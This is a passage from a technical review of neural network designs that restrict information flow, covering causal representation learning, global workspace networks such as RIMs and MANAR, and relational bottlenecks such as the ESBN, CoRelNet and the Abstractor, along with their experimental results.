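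Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with ten hidden variables, which a random neural network turned into twenty observed numbers. A suitable preference for sparse links improved recovery of the hidden variables, and the method clearly outperformed the alternatives. The preference usually still helped when the data broke the theorem's conditions, but not as much. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) extends the theory to cases where a learner can separate only some of the variables. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. The method compares activations for pairs of texts and assumes only a few concepts differ between them.

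### Good variables and new combinations

Even a system with the right variables may fail on unfamiliar combinations of them. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) trained networks to compress images into a few variables and then reconstruct the images from those variables. They left certain combinations out of the training images and tested whether the networks could reconstruct images that contained them.

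All the networks passed the easiest test, which was to draw small ellipses in one corner at certain angles after seeing ellipses there at other angles. They all failed a harder test, which was to draw a square on the right of the image when they had seen squares on the left and other shapes on the right, but never that combination. The more entangled networks tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew whichever familiar shape looked most like a square.

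Montero and colleagues then removed the encoder and gave a network the true shape, size, angle and position directly, but it still could not draw squares on the right. So the network failed because it had never learned to combine the variables freely. Even when a bottleneck carries exactly the right information, the network that uses it may have memorised only the usual combinations.

Later work has not settled how much disentanglement helps. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) reports that a separate study by Schott and colleagues, which tested 17 learning approaches, also found evidence that disentanglement doesn't solve the problem. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) calls the question an open topic of debate. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes it as unclear, and cites a 2024 study by Montero and colleagues in which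 highly disentangled models failed when the factors interacted. The sparse-graph approach does represent such interactions, but the network still has to learn the right rule for each one.

### Finding the links

A system that already has its variables still has to learn which ones affect which. The number of possible graphs makes this hard. Five variables allow 29,281 graphs of one-way links without loops, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. Several graphs may also fit the data equally well, as the two rain models do before the climate changes. A cautious system should therefore keep track of many plausible graphs rather than commit to one.

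Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, use a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, for this. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, and training makes the probability of each finished object proportional to a reward. Here the object is a graph *G*. The network starts with no links and repeatedly either adds one or stops. The reward is

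*R*(*G*) = *P*(*G*) *P*(*D* | *G*)

where *P*(*G*) is how plausible the graph was beforehand and *P*(*D* | *G*) is how well it accounts for the data *D*. By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained network would produce each graph as often as its probability given the data warrants. The logarithm of the reward is a sum with one term per variable, and each term depends only on that variable and its direct causes. Adding a link into one variable changes one term, so the system can leave all the others alone.

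With five variables, Deleu and colleagues could check the GFlowNet's estimates against the exact probabilities for all 29,281 graphs, and the two closely matched. The GFlowNet was also competitive with other methods on simulated data with twenty variables, and they ran further tests with fifty.

Real data proved harder. With 853 measurements of eleven proteins in human immune cells, the GFlowNet scored 0.541 at telling true links from absent ones, where guessing scores 0.5. The best of the six other methods scored 0.548. On a larger dataset of 5,400 measurements, some from experiments that disturbed particular proteins, the GFlowNet scored 0.700, against 0.816 for an exact calculation. The experiments probably helped, but the extra data may have too. The reference graph that defines the true links may also be wrong, since biologists may have missed some.

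Deleu's thesis, *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), reports a graph with 61 variables and treats scaling up as an open problem. A graph of the human genome would need about 20,000 variables, which would raise the number of possible one-way links from 3,660 to about 400 million. Some newer studies of how to train GFlowNets still use very small graphs for this task. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) found that none of three methods was consistently best on graphs with five to eight variables, and *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) compared methods on graphs with five variables.

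### Larger tests in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent tests of methods for learning variables from images use simulations, because researchers need to know the true variables to score the results. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides about 200,000 images and 3 million video frames from 24 kinds of scene, including road traffic and robots handling objects. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses this collection to compare ways of training an encoder.

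Methods that recovered a whole graph used much simpler pictures. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) generated 10,000 images of balls and a seesaw, and reduced each to 256 black or white pixels. Its method found four hidden yes/no variables from these pixels, such as whether one end of the seesaw was up, and recovered the links between them exactly.

Real images have proved harder to handle. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a box with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters in between. Five settings determine the image: the brightness of the red, green and blue light, and the angles of the two filters. The researchers chose these settings, so they knew the right answers.

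Gamella and colleagues tested a representative method from each of three families, and none recovered the settings consistently. One method, given 60,000 images, scored 0.285 on real images and 0.891 on simulated images of the same box, where 1 means a perfect match to the true settings. It also produced very different graphs each time they trained it from a new random start. They suspect that noise in the real light and camera is the cause, because the method assumes that the same settings always produce the same image. Another method could not separate the two filter angles, even though one of its inputs included an almost perfect measurement of one of them.

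An ordinary network trained with the correct answers could read all five settings from the images, so missing information does not explain the failure. Most of the methods struggled even with the simulated version. Gamella and colleagues caution that success in the box would not guarantee success elsewhere, but a method that fails there will probably fail in more complicated settings.

Systems do better with the same kind of apparatus when they are given the variables. *CDFM* (2026) trained a general-purpose model on synthetic data to work out which variables affect which. The model performed strongly on real measurements from a light tunnel like the one Gamella and colleagues used, and it transferred to 95 real cause-and-effect pairs from various sciences. Each column of data in these tests already represented one quantity, so the model did not have to find the variables in an image.

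## Networks built around a shared workspace

No method reliably finds good variables in real images, so researchers who build workspace networks usually fix the route that information must take between modules and let training on a task determine what information is sent. Experiments with these networks give more evidence about how useful the channel is than about whether people can understand its contents.

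### Recurrent Independent Mechanisms

The best-known workspace network grew out of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, or RIMs, which Anirudh Goyal, Alex Lamb and others introduced in 2019. A recurrent network takes in a sequence, such as the frames of a video, one step at a time and carries a vector called its state from each step to the next. RIMs divide this state among several modules.

At each step, the network uses attention to compare each module's state with the new input and give the module a relevance score. Only the few modules with the highest scores read the input and update their states. In a video of bouncing balls, for example, each module might track one ball. If a ball changed direction, only its module would need to change, which fits the assumption that most changes in the world affect few variables.

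Balls also collide, so the modules have to exchange information. In RIMs, each module can read from every other module through pairwise attention. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, replaced these direct exchanges with a shared workspace. They made the same change in several other networks, including transformers, where they treated each token position as a module even though the positions share parameters.

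### Writing and reading

The workspace is a matrix *M* with one row for each slot. Another matrix, *R*, has one row for each module. The network multiplies both by learned parameters to get a query for each slot, and a key and a value for each module:

*Q* = *MW*₁, *K* = *RW*₂, *V* = *RW*₃

A module's value is the content it offers, and its key is a label that the slots use to judge relevance. The new content for the slots is

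*N* = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

*QK*ᵀ contains a score for every pairing of a slot with a module, and *d* is the length of a key. The softmax function turns each slot's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The queries come from the slots, so the workspace's current contents affect what enters next.

Suppose four modules score 3, 2, 1 and 0 for a slot. Softmax gives them weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so even the weakest module contributes a little to the slot. Goyal and colleagues call this soft competition. In their stricter version, only the *k* modules with the highest scores may write. With *k* = 2, the weights become 0.73, 0.27, 0 and 0.

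Two gates then control how much old content survives:

*M*ₜ = *I* × tanh(*N*) + *F* × *M*ₜ₋₁

The input gate *I* and the forget gate *F* contain numbers between 0 and 1, and tanh maps the new content to values between −1 and 1. Where *F* is near 1 and *I* is near 0, a slot keeps its previous content.

Finally, every module reads from the workspace, including those that lost the competition. Module *k* compares its own query with a key from each slot, and adds a weighted mixture of the slots' values to its state:

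*h*ₖ ← *h*ₖ + Σⱼ *s*ₖⱼ*v*ⱼ

Here *v*ⱼ is the value from slot *j*, and *s*ₖⱼ is the weight that module *k* gives it. This step corresponds loosely to the broadcast in global workspace theory. The match is not exact because each module computes its own weights, and two modules can therefore receive quite different messages from the same workspace.

The workspace can also save computation. With *n* modules, pairwise attention computes *n*² scores. With *m* slots, writing takes about *nm* scores and reading takes another *nm*, so the workspace uses fewer scores if there are more than twice as many modules as slots. In one of the image tasks, 256 image patches shared 8 slots, which cuts the number of scores from 65,536 to 4,096. With 10 modules and 4 slots, the number only falls from 100 to 80, and with 8 slots it rises to 160.

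### Results on images, text and games

Goyal and colleagues compared networks with and without a workspace on a range of tasks.

| Task | What shares the workspace | Slots | Compared with | Result with the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a triangle is equilateral | 256 image patches | 8 | Ordinary transformer | Faster learning, higher accuracy |
| Answering questions about six shapes | 25 image patches and the question | 8 | Ordinary transformer | Faster learning, higher accuracy |
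| Locating a hidden object in a video | 10 groups of frames | 8 | Ordinary transformer | 71.3% correct, against 70.8% |
| Drawing four digits pixel by pixel | 4 modules | 2 | Same modules, linked in pairs | Error of 0.000042, against 0.000050 |
| Predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles | 4 modules | 2 | Same modules, linked in pairs | Better predictions |

The tasks with triangles and shapes are the clearest tests of a bottleneck. In both, the network takes its answer from an extra position that starts with no information about the image. Positions communicate only through the workspace, so everything that affects the answer has to pass through the eight slots. RIMs with a workspace are less restricted, because each module can also read the input directly.

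In the video task, ten groups of frames share eight slots, so the workspace is barely a bottleneck. The gain of half a percentage point is also close to the margins of 0.3 and 0.4 points that Goyal and colleagues report for the two scores.

The last two tasks used a transformer that divides the vector at each position among four modules. In the digit task, each module has 40 numbers, or 160 in total, and the shared workspace has two slots of 160 numbers each. In the word task, the modules have 1,024 numbers in total and the workspace has 2,048. In both tasks the workspace holds twice as many numbers as the modules combined, so its size does not make it a bottleneck. Competition may still have limited what got through, since only two of the four modules could write to the workspace in the best network on the word task. Goyal and colleagues also note that the modular transformer does poorly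 on this text without a workspace. Their comparison does not include an ordinary transformer, so the workspace may only have repaired a weak design.

Two experiments come closer to testing generalisation. In one, Goyal and colleagues trained RIMs with ten modules on one Atari game for 10 million steps, then on a different game for 10 million more. Over 36 pairs of games, the median score with a workspace was 1.13 times the score without one on the first game and 1.11 times on the second. Because the networks also trained extensively on the second game, this measures how well learning carries over rather than how the networks perform in an unfamiliar situation.

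In the other experiment, networks received ten frames of bouncing balls and predicted the next 35. RIMs with a workspace outperformed ordinary RIMs and an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, and the gap grew with the number of balls and the number of steps predicted.

Goyal and colleagues also used the questions about shapes to test which features of the workspace mattered. A transformer with two rounds of ordinary attention in each layer did much worse than the workspace version, so extra communication alone does not explain the gain. When they cleared the workspace at every layer, the network learned much more slowly. Keeping content from one layer to the next therefore matters, at least on this task, but a wide memory could do that as well as a narrow one.

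### Changing the number of slots

Goyal and colleagues tested the effect of workspace width directly by varying the number of slots available to SCOFF, a modular network that predicted the motion of bouncing balls. They measured its prediction error and how cleanly its internal representation separated the balls, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

| Slots | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
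|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

Goyal and colleagues take the drop at ten slots as evidence that limited capacity helps. This is their paper's most direct evidence for a narrow channel, because the networks in these rows differ only in the number of slots. But going from eight slots to ten removes a surprisingly large share of the benefit, nearly all of it, which might mean that the larger workspace was harder to train for some other reason. The comparison also covers only one task.

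The best result, at five slots, happens to match the upper end of Cowan's estimate for human working memory. Eight slots did almost as well, and the best number probably depends on how many objects are in the scene. A designer who doesn't know what a system will face can't easily choose the right number of slots in advance, and a wrong choice can do harm, since the network with two slots did worse than the one with no workspace.

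Stricter competition had no consistent effect. On the video task, soft competition was slightly better at identifying the location with one guess (71.3 per cent against 71.1), and letting only the top five groups of frames write to the workspace was slightly better with five guesses (88.6 against 88.3). On the word task, strict competition did best.

### Translating between trained networks

In 2021, Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai proposed a "global latent workspace" to connect networks that have already learned separately, such as one for images and one for text. Each network has its own internal code, and the workspace translates between these codes. Goyal and colleagues instead train all the modules together, so the modules can develop a common code as they learn.

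One reason to use a shared workspace is that other methods need a lot of paired data. In *Deep Learning & the Global Workspace Theory*, VanRullen (2024) points out that CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, learned from 400 million pairs. He estimates that a child gets far fewer than a million explicit examples.

Benjamin Devillers, Léopold Maytié and VanRullen tested the idea by freezing a vision network and a language network and training only small networks that encode into the workspace and decode from it. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, applied the same method to handwritten digits. For a picture of a 7 and the label "7", it has four objectives:

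1. The picture and the label should have similar representations in the workspace.
2. Encoding the picture and decoding it as a label should give "7", and the reverse should give the right picture.
3. Encoding the label and decoding it as a label should return "7".
4. Translating the label into a picture and back again should also return "7".

The first two objectives require matched pairs, but the other two need only pictures or only labels, which are much easier to collect. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) reports that this training reduced the number of pairs needed for alignment and translation. Some pairs are still needed to establish what the representations mean, because a network that always turned the label "7" into a picture of a 3, and pictures of a 3 back into "7", would satisfy the last two objectives perfectly.

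### Chaining operations

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen tested whether a workspace could help a network carry out several steps in a row. Their network adds two numbers by counting. Its instruction is the amount to add, from 1 to 9. It receives the starting digit, from 0 to 9, only at the first step. The answer is the last digit of the sum, so 8 plus 5 gives 3.

Three modules share the workspace. One reads the starting digit, one adds 1 to whatever is in the workspace, and one gives the answer. A separate network called the router sets a gate for each module, and the new content of the workspace is

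*w*ₜ = *g*₁*a*ₜ + *g*₂*b*ₜ + *g*₃*c*ₜ

where *a*ₜ, *b*ₜ and *c*ₜ are what the input, increment and output modules offer. The gates are positive and add up to 1, so opening one closes the others. To add 3 to 2, the router should open the input gate once, which puts 2 in the workspace. It should then open the increment gate three times, giving 3, 4 and 5, and finally the output gate. The router has 20 steps, and training scores the answer at every step, so it pays to finish early.

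In the simpler of two versions, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen built the three modules by hand and trained only the router. The workspace has ten numbers, one for each digit, and the increment module moves the active entry along one place. When it holds a single digit, the workspace carries about 3.3 bits, far less than those of Goyal and colleagues could. The trained network was correct on all 90 combinations of instruction and digit.

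The other version starts from images of handwritten digits and learns most of its parts. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen gave it the correct sequence of gates while it learned to increment, then trained the router to find the sequence itself. This version reached 90.0 per cent.

They then tested whether the network could handle instructions not seen in training, including larger ones that require longer chains. They retrained the simpler version with some instructions left out and compared it with an LSTM and a small transformer. Both did worse as the instructions moved further beyond the training range. The workspace network beat them in every condition except when trained on 1 to 7 and tested on 8. It also showed signs of counting. The time it took to become confident rose in proportion to the number being added, and its state while adding one number closely resembled its state one step later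 while adding the next larger number. The LSTM and the transformer showed neither pattern.

This comparison favours the workspace network, because it received a perfect increment module and only had to learn how many times to open a gate, while the others had to learn addition from scratch. To show that the narrow workspace helped, researchers would have to give the other networks the same module, or widen the workspace and see whether performance fell. The result does support Goyal and Bengio's broader point that a network that reuses a rule can generalise beyond its training data more easily than one that memorises answers.

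The design also shows how much reasoning can happen outside a workspace. Someone watching the workspace would see 4, then 5, then 6, but not how many increments remain. That count is in the router, which receives the instruction directly and never sends it through the workspace.

### Replacing attention in larger models

Some designs from 2026 put a workspace into transformers of a more practical size. Jahshan, Ben Ishay and Yavits (2026), in *MANAR*, replace pairwise attention with a workspace that stays the same size however long the input is. The network has a memory of learned vectors, which they call concepts, and retrieves *m* of them for each input. Each retrieved concept takes in information from the whole input and becomes one row of the workspace:

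*r*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ₀*c*ᵢ + Σⱼ *S*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ

Here *c*ᵢ is the stored concept, *v*ⱼ is the value from token *j*, and the weights *S* add up to 1. Each token then reads the *m* rows along with a window of neighbouring tokens.

For example, with an input of 10,000 tokens, 100 rows and a window of 100 neighbours, writing needs 1 million scores and reading needs 2 million, compared with 100 million for pairwise attention. Doubling the input length doubles this work but quadruples the work of pairwise attention.

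The stored concepts also let a layer produce results that ordinary attention cannot. Ordinary attention only averages its inputs, so from the values 2 and 4 it can produce only values between 2 and 4. If a stored value of 10 gets half the weight and the two inputs split the rest equally, the result is 6.5. This could make a row harder to read, because its content comes partly from the input and partly from memory. The "concepts" are also just learned vectors, and nothing makes them correspond to human ideas.

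Jahshan and colleagues report that MANAR matched or exceeded strong baselines on language, images and speech. It scored 85.1 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, correctly classified 83.9 per cent of images in the ImageNet-1K benchmark, and got 2.7 per cent of words wrong when transcribing speech. It was up to 14.8 times faster and used up to 9.3 times less memory. It can also start from the parameters of an existing transformer, so adopting it takes less training than adopting a design that must be trained from scratch. So far it applies to encoders, which analyse an input rather than generate text.

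A lot of information can bypass MANAR's workspace, because neighbouring tokens exchange information directly. Over many layers, that information can spread well beyond the original window. The workspace therefore limits how distant parts of a text communicate within one layer, but not everything the model can use to reach an answer.

Zafeirios Fountas and colleagues added a workspace to already trained language models. Their Global Key-Value Workspace, presented on a conference poster in 2026, uses the key-value cache, which stores a key and a value for each earlier token so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Three members of the team had previously worked on *Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025), a design that periodically consolidates this cache.

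According to Huang and Wang, the Global Key-Value Workspace selects components of the cache, writes them to the workspace and broadcasts the result to all components. This improved reasoning, though they do not say by how much. Selecting fewer components kept much of the performance of a full broadcast and needed less computation. The gain therefore seems to have come from sharing information widely, and narrowing the channel seems to have lowered performance somewhat. With the bouncing balls, by contrast, too many slots made the network perform worse.

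### Workspaces that connect language-model agents

A workspace can also connect whole language models, each instructed to play a different role. The Conscious Turing Machine, which Lenore and Manuel Blum described in 2022, is a formal model of such an arrangement, with processors that could be of any type. Its workspace holds one short message at a time. Messages compete in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and those with higher scores are more likely to advance. With 1,024 processors, ten rounds would select one message, which all the processors would then receive.

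*"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (Shang, 2026) builds a similar cycle from language-model agents. An attention agent first retrieves relevant material from a long-term memory. A generator proposes several thoughts, and a critic scores each from −5 to +5. A "meta" agent then chooses one, not necessarily the highest-scoring, adds it to a shared short-term memory, and decides whether the system should reply or go through another cycle. If recent thoughts become too alike, the system makes the generator's choices more random to stop the agents from agreeing indefinitely.

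Only one thought enters the workspace in each cycle, but the agents also receive earlier thoughts, new input, retrieved memories and a fixed description of the system's character. When the short-term memory grows past a set number of tokens, the system replaces it with a summary. The design therefore limits how fast the shared memory can change, not how much information the agents reason from. Each agent is also a complete language model, and the workspace does not restrict the agent's internal computation.

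*Through the Looking Glass* (Hsing, 2026) reports test results for MIRROR, a system that gives language models features drawn from theories of consciousness. Models using MIRROR improved on the baselines by 21 per cent on average, mostly in cases where a model had to combine information from different times while under social pressure. This pattern suggests that the benefit came from keeping information available, which a large shared memory could also do.

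### Scale, tasks and readability

The most informative experiments on narrow channels are also the smallest. The digit-drawing networks of Goyal and colleagues had between 1 and 1.8 million parameters, while language models in everyday use have billions. Their image tasks took about six hours on one graphics processor. Most of the tasks had a single correct answer that depended on a few objects, such as three clusters of dots or a handful of balls, so a small channel should have been enough. MANAR and the Global Key-Value Workspace handle more varied material, but they relax the restriction or benefit from sharing information more widely.

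These comparisons usually measure whether a network performs better with a workspace, not whether it relies on the workspace. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) tests for this reliance by intervening on what trained networks write to the workspace and read from it.

Researchers have paid less attention to whether people can read a workspace. Goyal and colleagues describe the division of labour in their digit-drawing network as more interpretable with a workspace. Different modules then handled the middle of the digits, the gaps between them, and the space above and below, whereas a single module was active for every pixel when the network had no workspace. This shows which module was working, but not what the workspace's slots contained.

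Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen examined the contents of their workspace by decoding each state into an image, which let them watch a 0 become a 1, then a 2, and so on up to 9. Clustering measures also showed that the workspace separated the ten digits more cleanly than the vision network's code did. Training had tied the workspace to labelled digits, so both results are due in large part to the labels and may have little to do with the workspace's small size. After the network had answered, the router often kept incrementing, and the images turned into nonsense that had no effect on the answer. A reader would also have needed to watch the gates to know which images to ignore.

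The agent systems are easier to inspect because agents like Shang's exchange ordinary text. Hsing also lists inspectable internal states among MIRROR's contributions. In Shang's system, however, a separate agent answers the user without revealing the thinking behind the reply, so the user sees less than someone who can read the agents' messages. Neither Goyal and colleagues nor Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen tested whether people could predict a network's answer, or find a deliberately planted error, from the workspace alone.

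## Bottlenecks that pass only relations

A shared workspace limits how much information modules can exchange, but not what kind. A relational bottleneck gives later stages of the network only information about how items compare with one another. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) named the idea in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* and argued that it could explain how people learn abstract rules from few examples.

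### The relation matrix

In the simplest design, an encoder turns each item into a vector *z*, and the network compares every pair of vectors:

*R*ᵢⱼ = *z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ

The dot means multiplying matching entries of two vectors and adding the results. Among vectors of equal magnitude, this score is highest when the two are identical. The later stages receive only the matrix *R*. Webb and colleagues call a task relational if such comparisons contain everything about the items that helps predict the answer.

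The matrix need not be small. With 200 items and 128 numbers per vector, the vectors contain 25,600 numbers and the matrix contains 40,000.

*Relational Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2026) uses the name in a newer and quite different way. In this paper, a vision-language model describes an image as subject-predicate-object triplets, then answers from the triplets without the image. Unlike a relation matrix, a triplet such as "dog, chases, ball" includes the names of the objects.

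### A rule that carries over to new shapes

Suppose a network is learning to recognise the pattern A-B-A from circles and squares. The encoder represents a circle as (1, 0) and a square as (0, 1), so circle, square, circle produces this matrix:

| | Circle | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Square | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After training, the network meets a crescent and an arrow for the first time. The encoder represents them as (0.6, 0.8) and (0.96, −0.28):

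| | Crescent | Arrow | Crescent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescent | 1 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Arrow | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Crescent | 1 | 0.35 | 1 |

To tell A-B-A from A-B-B, the network only has to learn to check whether the third item is more like the first or the second. It compares similarities of 1 and 0 for the circles and squares, and 1 and 0.35 for the new shapes, so the same rule gives the right answer for both. A network that reads the vectors directly has only learned what to do with (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its response to (0.6, 0.8) could be anything.

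This works only if the encoder gives the new shapes different vectors. If it represented both the crescent and the arrow as (0.6, 0.8), every entry would be 1 and the pattern would look like A-A-A. *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (Kerg, Mittal and colleagues, 2022) found that this condition is easy to meet in simple cases. Even an encoder with random, untrained parameters usually gives different images different vectors, and networks with such encoders did well on basic tasks.

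The encoder must also ignore differences that don't matter, which is harder. When Kerg and colleagues put the shapes on coloured backgrounds irrelevant to the answer, random encoders did poorly. Trained encoders struggled too, and often needed a strong training penalty to suppress this information.

### The Emergent Symbol Binding Network

Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, had already built a network with this restriction, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN). It takes in images one at a time. A recurrent network, the controller, produces a tag for each image, and the memory stores the tag next to the image's vector. When a new image arrives, the memory compares its vector with the stored ones and returns a mixture of their tags, weighted by similarity, and a confidence value for the match. The controller receives this mixture and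 the confidence value but never the image vectors.

If the images are a circle, a square and another circle, in that order, the controller might tag the first circle as "first". The square retrieves this tag with low confidence, since nothing else is in memory yet. The second circle retrieves it with high confidence, so the controller can detect that the first and third images match. Replacing the circles with crescents and the square with an arrow would lead to the same tags.

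Webb and colleagues used 100 written characters, held some out of training, and tested the networks only on the held-out characters. In the hardest condition, the networks trained on five characters, or two for the same/different task. The last four columns give the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Characters in training | Training problems | ESBN | Transformer | LSTM | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
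| Are two characters the same? | 2 | 4 | 100.0 | 72.3 | 54.8 | 50 |
| Which pair has the same relation as a sample pair? | 5 | 480 | 95.0 | 79.8 | 60.7 | 50 |
| Which character completes a set of three? | 5 | 360 | 99.7 | 32.1 | 34.8 | 25 |
| Which character completes a pattern such as A-B-A? | 5 | 8,640 | 99.2 | 67.1 | 62.5 | 25 |

The gap nearly disappears when the training data is more varied. When training included 50 of the characters and 4,900 to 10,000 problems, the transformer and the LSTM scored between 94.8 and 100 per cent on all four tasks. The ESBN's advantage is therefore mostly in learning from very few examples.

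The ESBN's scores depend partly on the bottleneck and partly on temporal context normalisation, which rescales each image's vector relative to the other images in the same problem. Without the normalisation, the ESBN did no better than guessing on the same/different task, even with all 100 characters in training, though more tuning might have helped. On the set-of-three task with five characters, its score fell from 99.7 to 62.0. Every network in the table used the normalisation, so the comparison between networks is fair, but the normalisation itself builds in a kind of comparison between items.

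Processing items in pairs is not enough either, because a general-purpose network can memorise what particular characters look like. The Relation Net, an earlier design that applies such a network to every pair, scored 66.8 per cent on the same/different task after training on two characters.

In their 2023 review, Webb and colleagues describe a further experiment in which networks learned to count out a requested number of objects. The ESBN learned the numbers up to four gradually and, after reaching five, quickly learned the higher ones, much as children do. A transformer took about as long to learn each number as the one before, and an LSTM took longer with each new number.

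### CoRelNet

Kerg, Bengio and colleagues asked which parts of the ESBN were necessary. Their Compositional Relational Network, or CoRelNet, has no memory or controller. It computes the relation matrix, applies softmax to each row, and passes the result to a small feedforward network. They trained it on shapes made of five squares and tested it on shapes made of six. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

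| Task | CoRelNet | ESBN | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two objects the same? | 94.7 | 60.9 | 96.3 | 96.4 |
| Do the outer two of three objects match? | 96.6 | 79.5 | 90.9 | 94.9 |
| Do two rows follow the same pattern? | 97.7 | 81.1 | 50.3 | 50.1 |
| Do two objects share colour, shape, both or neither? | 47.2 | 31.2 | 89.1 | 80.1 |
| Is the darker object on the left? | 99.2 | 49.9 | 96.0 | 97.2 |

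CoRelNet had its largest advantage in comparing the patterns of two rows, where the transformer and the LSTM did no better than chance. It did badly on the question about colour and shape, probably because it computes only one similarity score for each pair of objects. That score can show that two objects are partly alike, but not whether they share a colour or a shape.

The last row is odd because darkness is a property of a single object, which the matrix is supposed to exclude. Darkness probably leaks in because the objects sit in a grid with blank squares, and the matrix also compares each object with the blanks and with itself. These comparisons can reveal how dark the object is. More generally, if one item is always the same, each other item's similarity to it gives information about that other item alone.

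Kerg and colleagues also tested the restriction directly by giving the later stages of the ESBN and CoRelNet the image vectors as well as the relations. Average accuracy on unseen shapes fell. Since the networks were otherwise the same, this drop is better evidence that the bottleneck helps than a comparison with a transformer.

### The Abstractor

Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, brought the restriction to transformers. In ordinary attention, softmax(*QKᵀ*)*V*, the queries, keys and values all come from the items. The Abstractor computes

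*A* = σ(*QK*ᵀ) *S*

Here σ is softmax or another simple function, and *S* contains learned vectors called symbols. The simplest version has one symbol for each position, regardless of the item there. If σ leaves the scores unchanged and the queries and keys are the item vectors themselves, the first position in the earlier example receives *s*₁ + *s*₃ for the circles and square, and *s*₁ + 0.35*s*₂ + *s*₃ for the crescents and arrow. In both cases, the result mainly shows that the first item matches the third.

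Queries and keys normally have separate parameters, so the score for "A compared with B" can differ from the score for "B compared with A". Relations such as "greater than" require this. Altabaa and colleagues put 64 random objects in a fixed order, trained networks on up to half of the 4,096 possible pairs, and tested them on unseen pairs. The Abstractor and a version of CoRelNet with separate queries and keys learned the order, but the standard CoRelNet could not learn it at all.

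They also trained networks to sort lists of ten objects. The Abstractor needed far fewer examples than a transformer. It also needed far fewer than an otherwise identical network with ordinary attention instead of relational attention, which again suggests that the restriction itself helped. Training first on a similar sorting task sped up the Abstractor's learning but not the transformer's.

### Tasks that need the features

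One objection to passing only relations is that most real tasks depend on what the items are. The sequences "dog, cat, dog" and "plane, car, plane" can produce the same relation matrix, so a network that receives only the matrix can't tell which sequence contains a dog. Altabaa and colleagues accept this objection and class language and mathematics as only partly relational. For mathematics problems, they let the later stages read both the Abstractor's output and an ordinary encoder's. On five kinds of problem, this network learned faster than transformers, including one with about as many parameters.

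*Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2024) introduces the Dual Attention Transformer, which combines the two routes within each layer. A transformer layer runs several attention operations, or heads, in parallel. In this model, some heads pass on features as usual and the rest pass on relations and symbols. With half the heads of each kind, it correctly classified 89.7 per cent of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 benchmark, compared with 86.4 per cent for an ordinary transformer with more parameters.

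They also trained language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, but the gains were modest. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, fell from 16.94 to 16.09 at about 350 million parameters, and by less in larger models.

*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) tested relational attention on the BabyLM challenge, where models learn from as little text as a child might hear. After training on 10 million words, the best hybrid scored 70.66 per cent on a test of grammar, and the best ordinary transformer scored 68.16. The gain was largest for sentence structure, such as agreement between subject and verb. The models also differed in other details, so relational attention may not explain the whole gain.

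When Brasoveanu and colleagues varied how many of the twelve heads were relational, accuracy peaked at six but fell overall as the number grew. Some relational processing seems to help with language, but more of it leaves less capacity for processing the words themselves.

The hybrids are no longer strict bottlenecks, because the ordinary heads are a bypass.

### Who chooses the relation

Another objection is that the designer builds in much of the solution. A network built to compare items by similarity already has an advantage on questions about which items are the same. The designer also decides what counts as an item, and in the ESBN experiments every image contained exactly one character.

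Webb and colleagues reply that training the encoders determines which features the network compares, and that dot products between separately encoded items can approximate any relation. *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions* (2023) extends the approach to relations between relations, such as whether two groups of objects follow the same pattern.

However, Kerg and colleagues found that CoRelNet and the ESBN generalised worse on their basic tasks with separate encoders, even though training could have made the two encoders identical. Separate encoders can also let features through. If the key encoder produces the same vector *c* for every item, then *R*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢ · *c*, which depends only on item *i* and could encode that item's colour. The Abstractor therefore discourages the network from passing on features but cannot prevent it.

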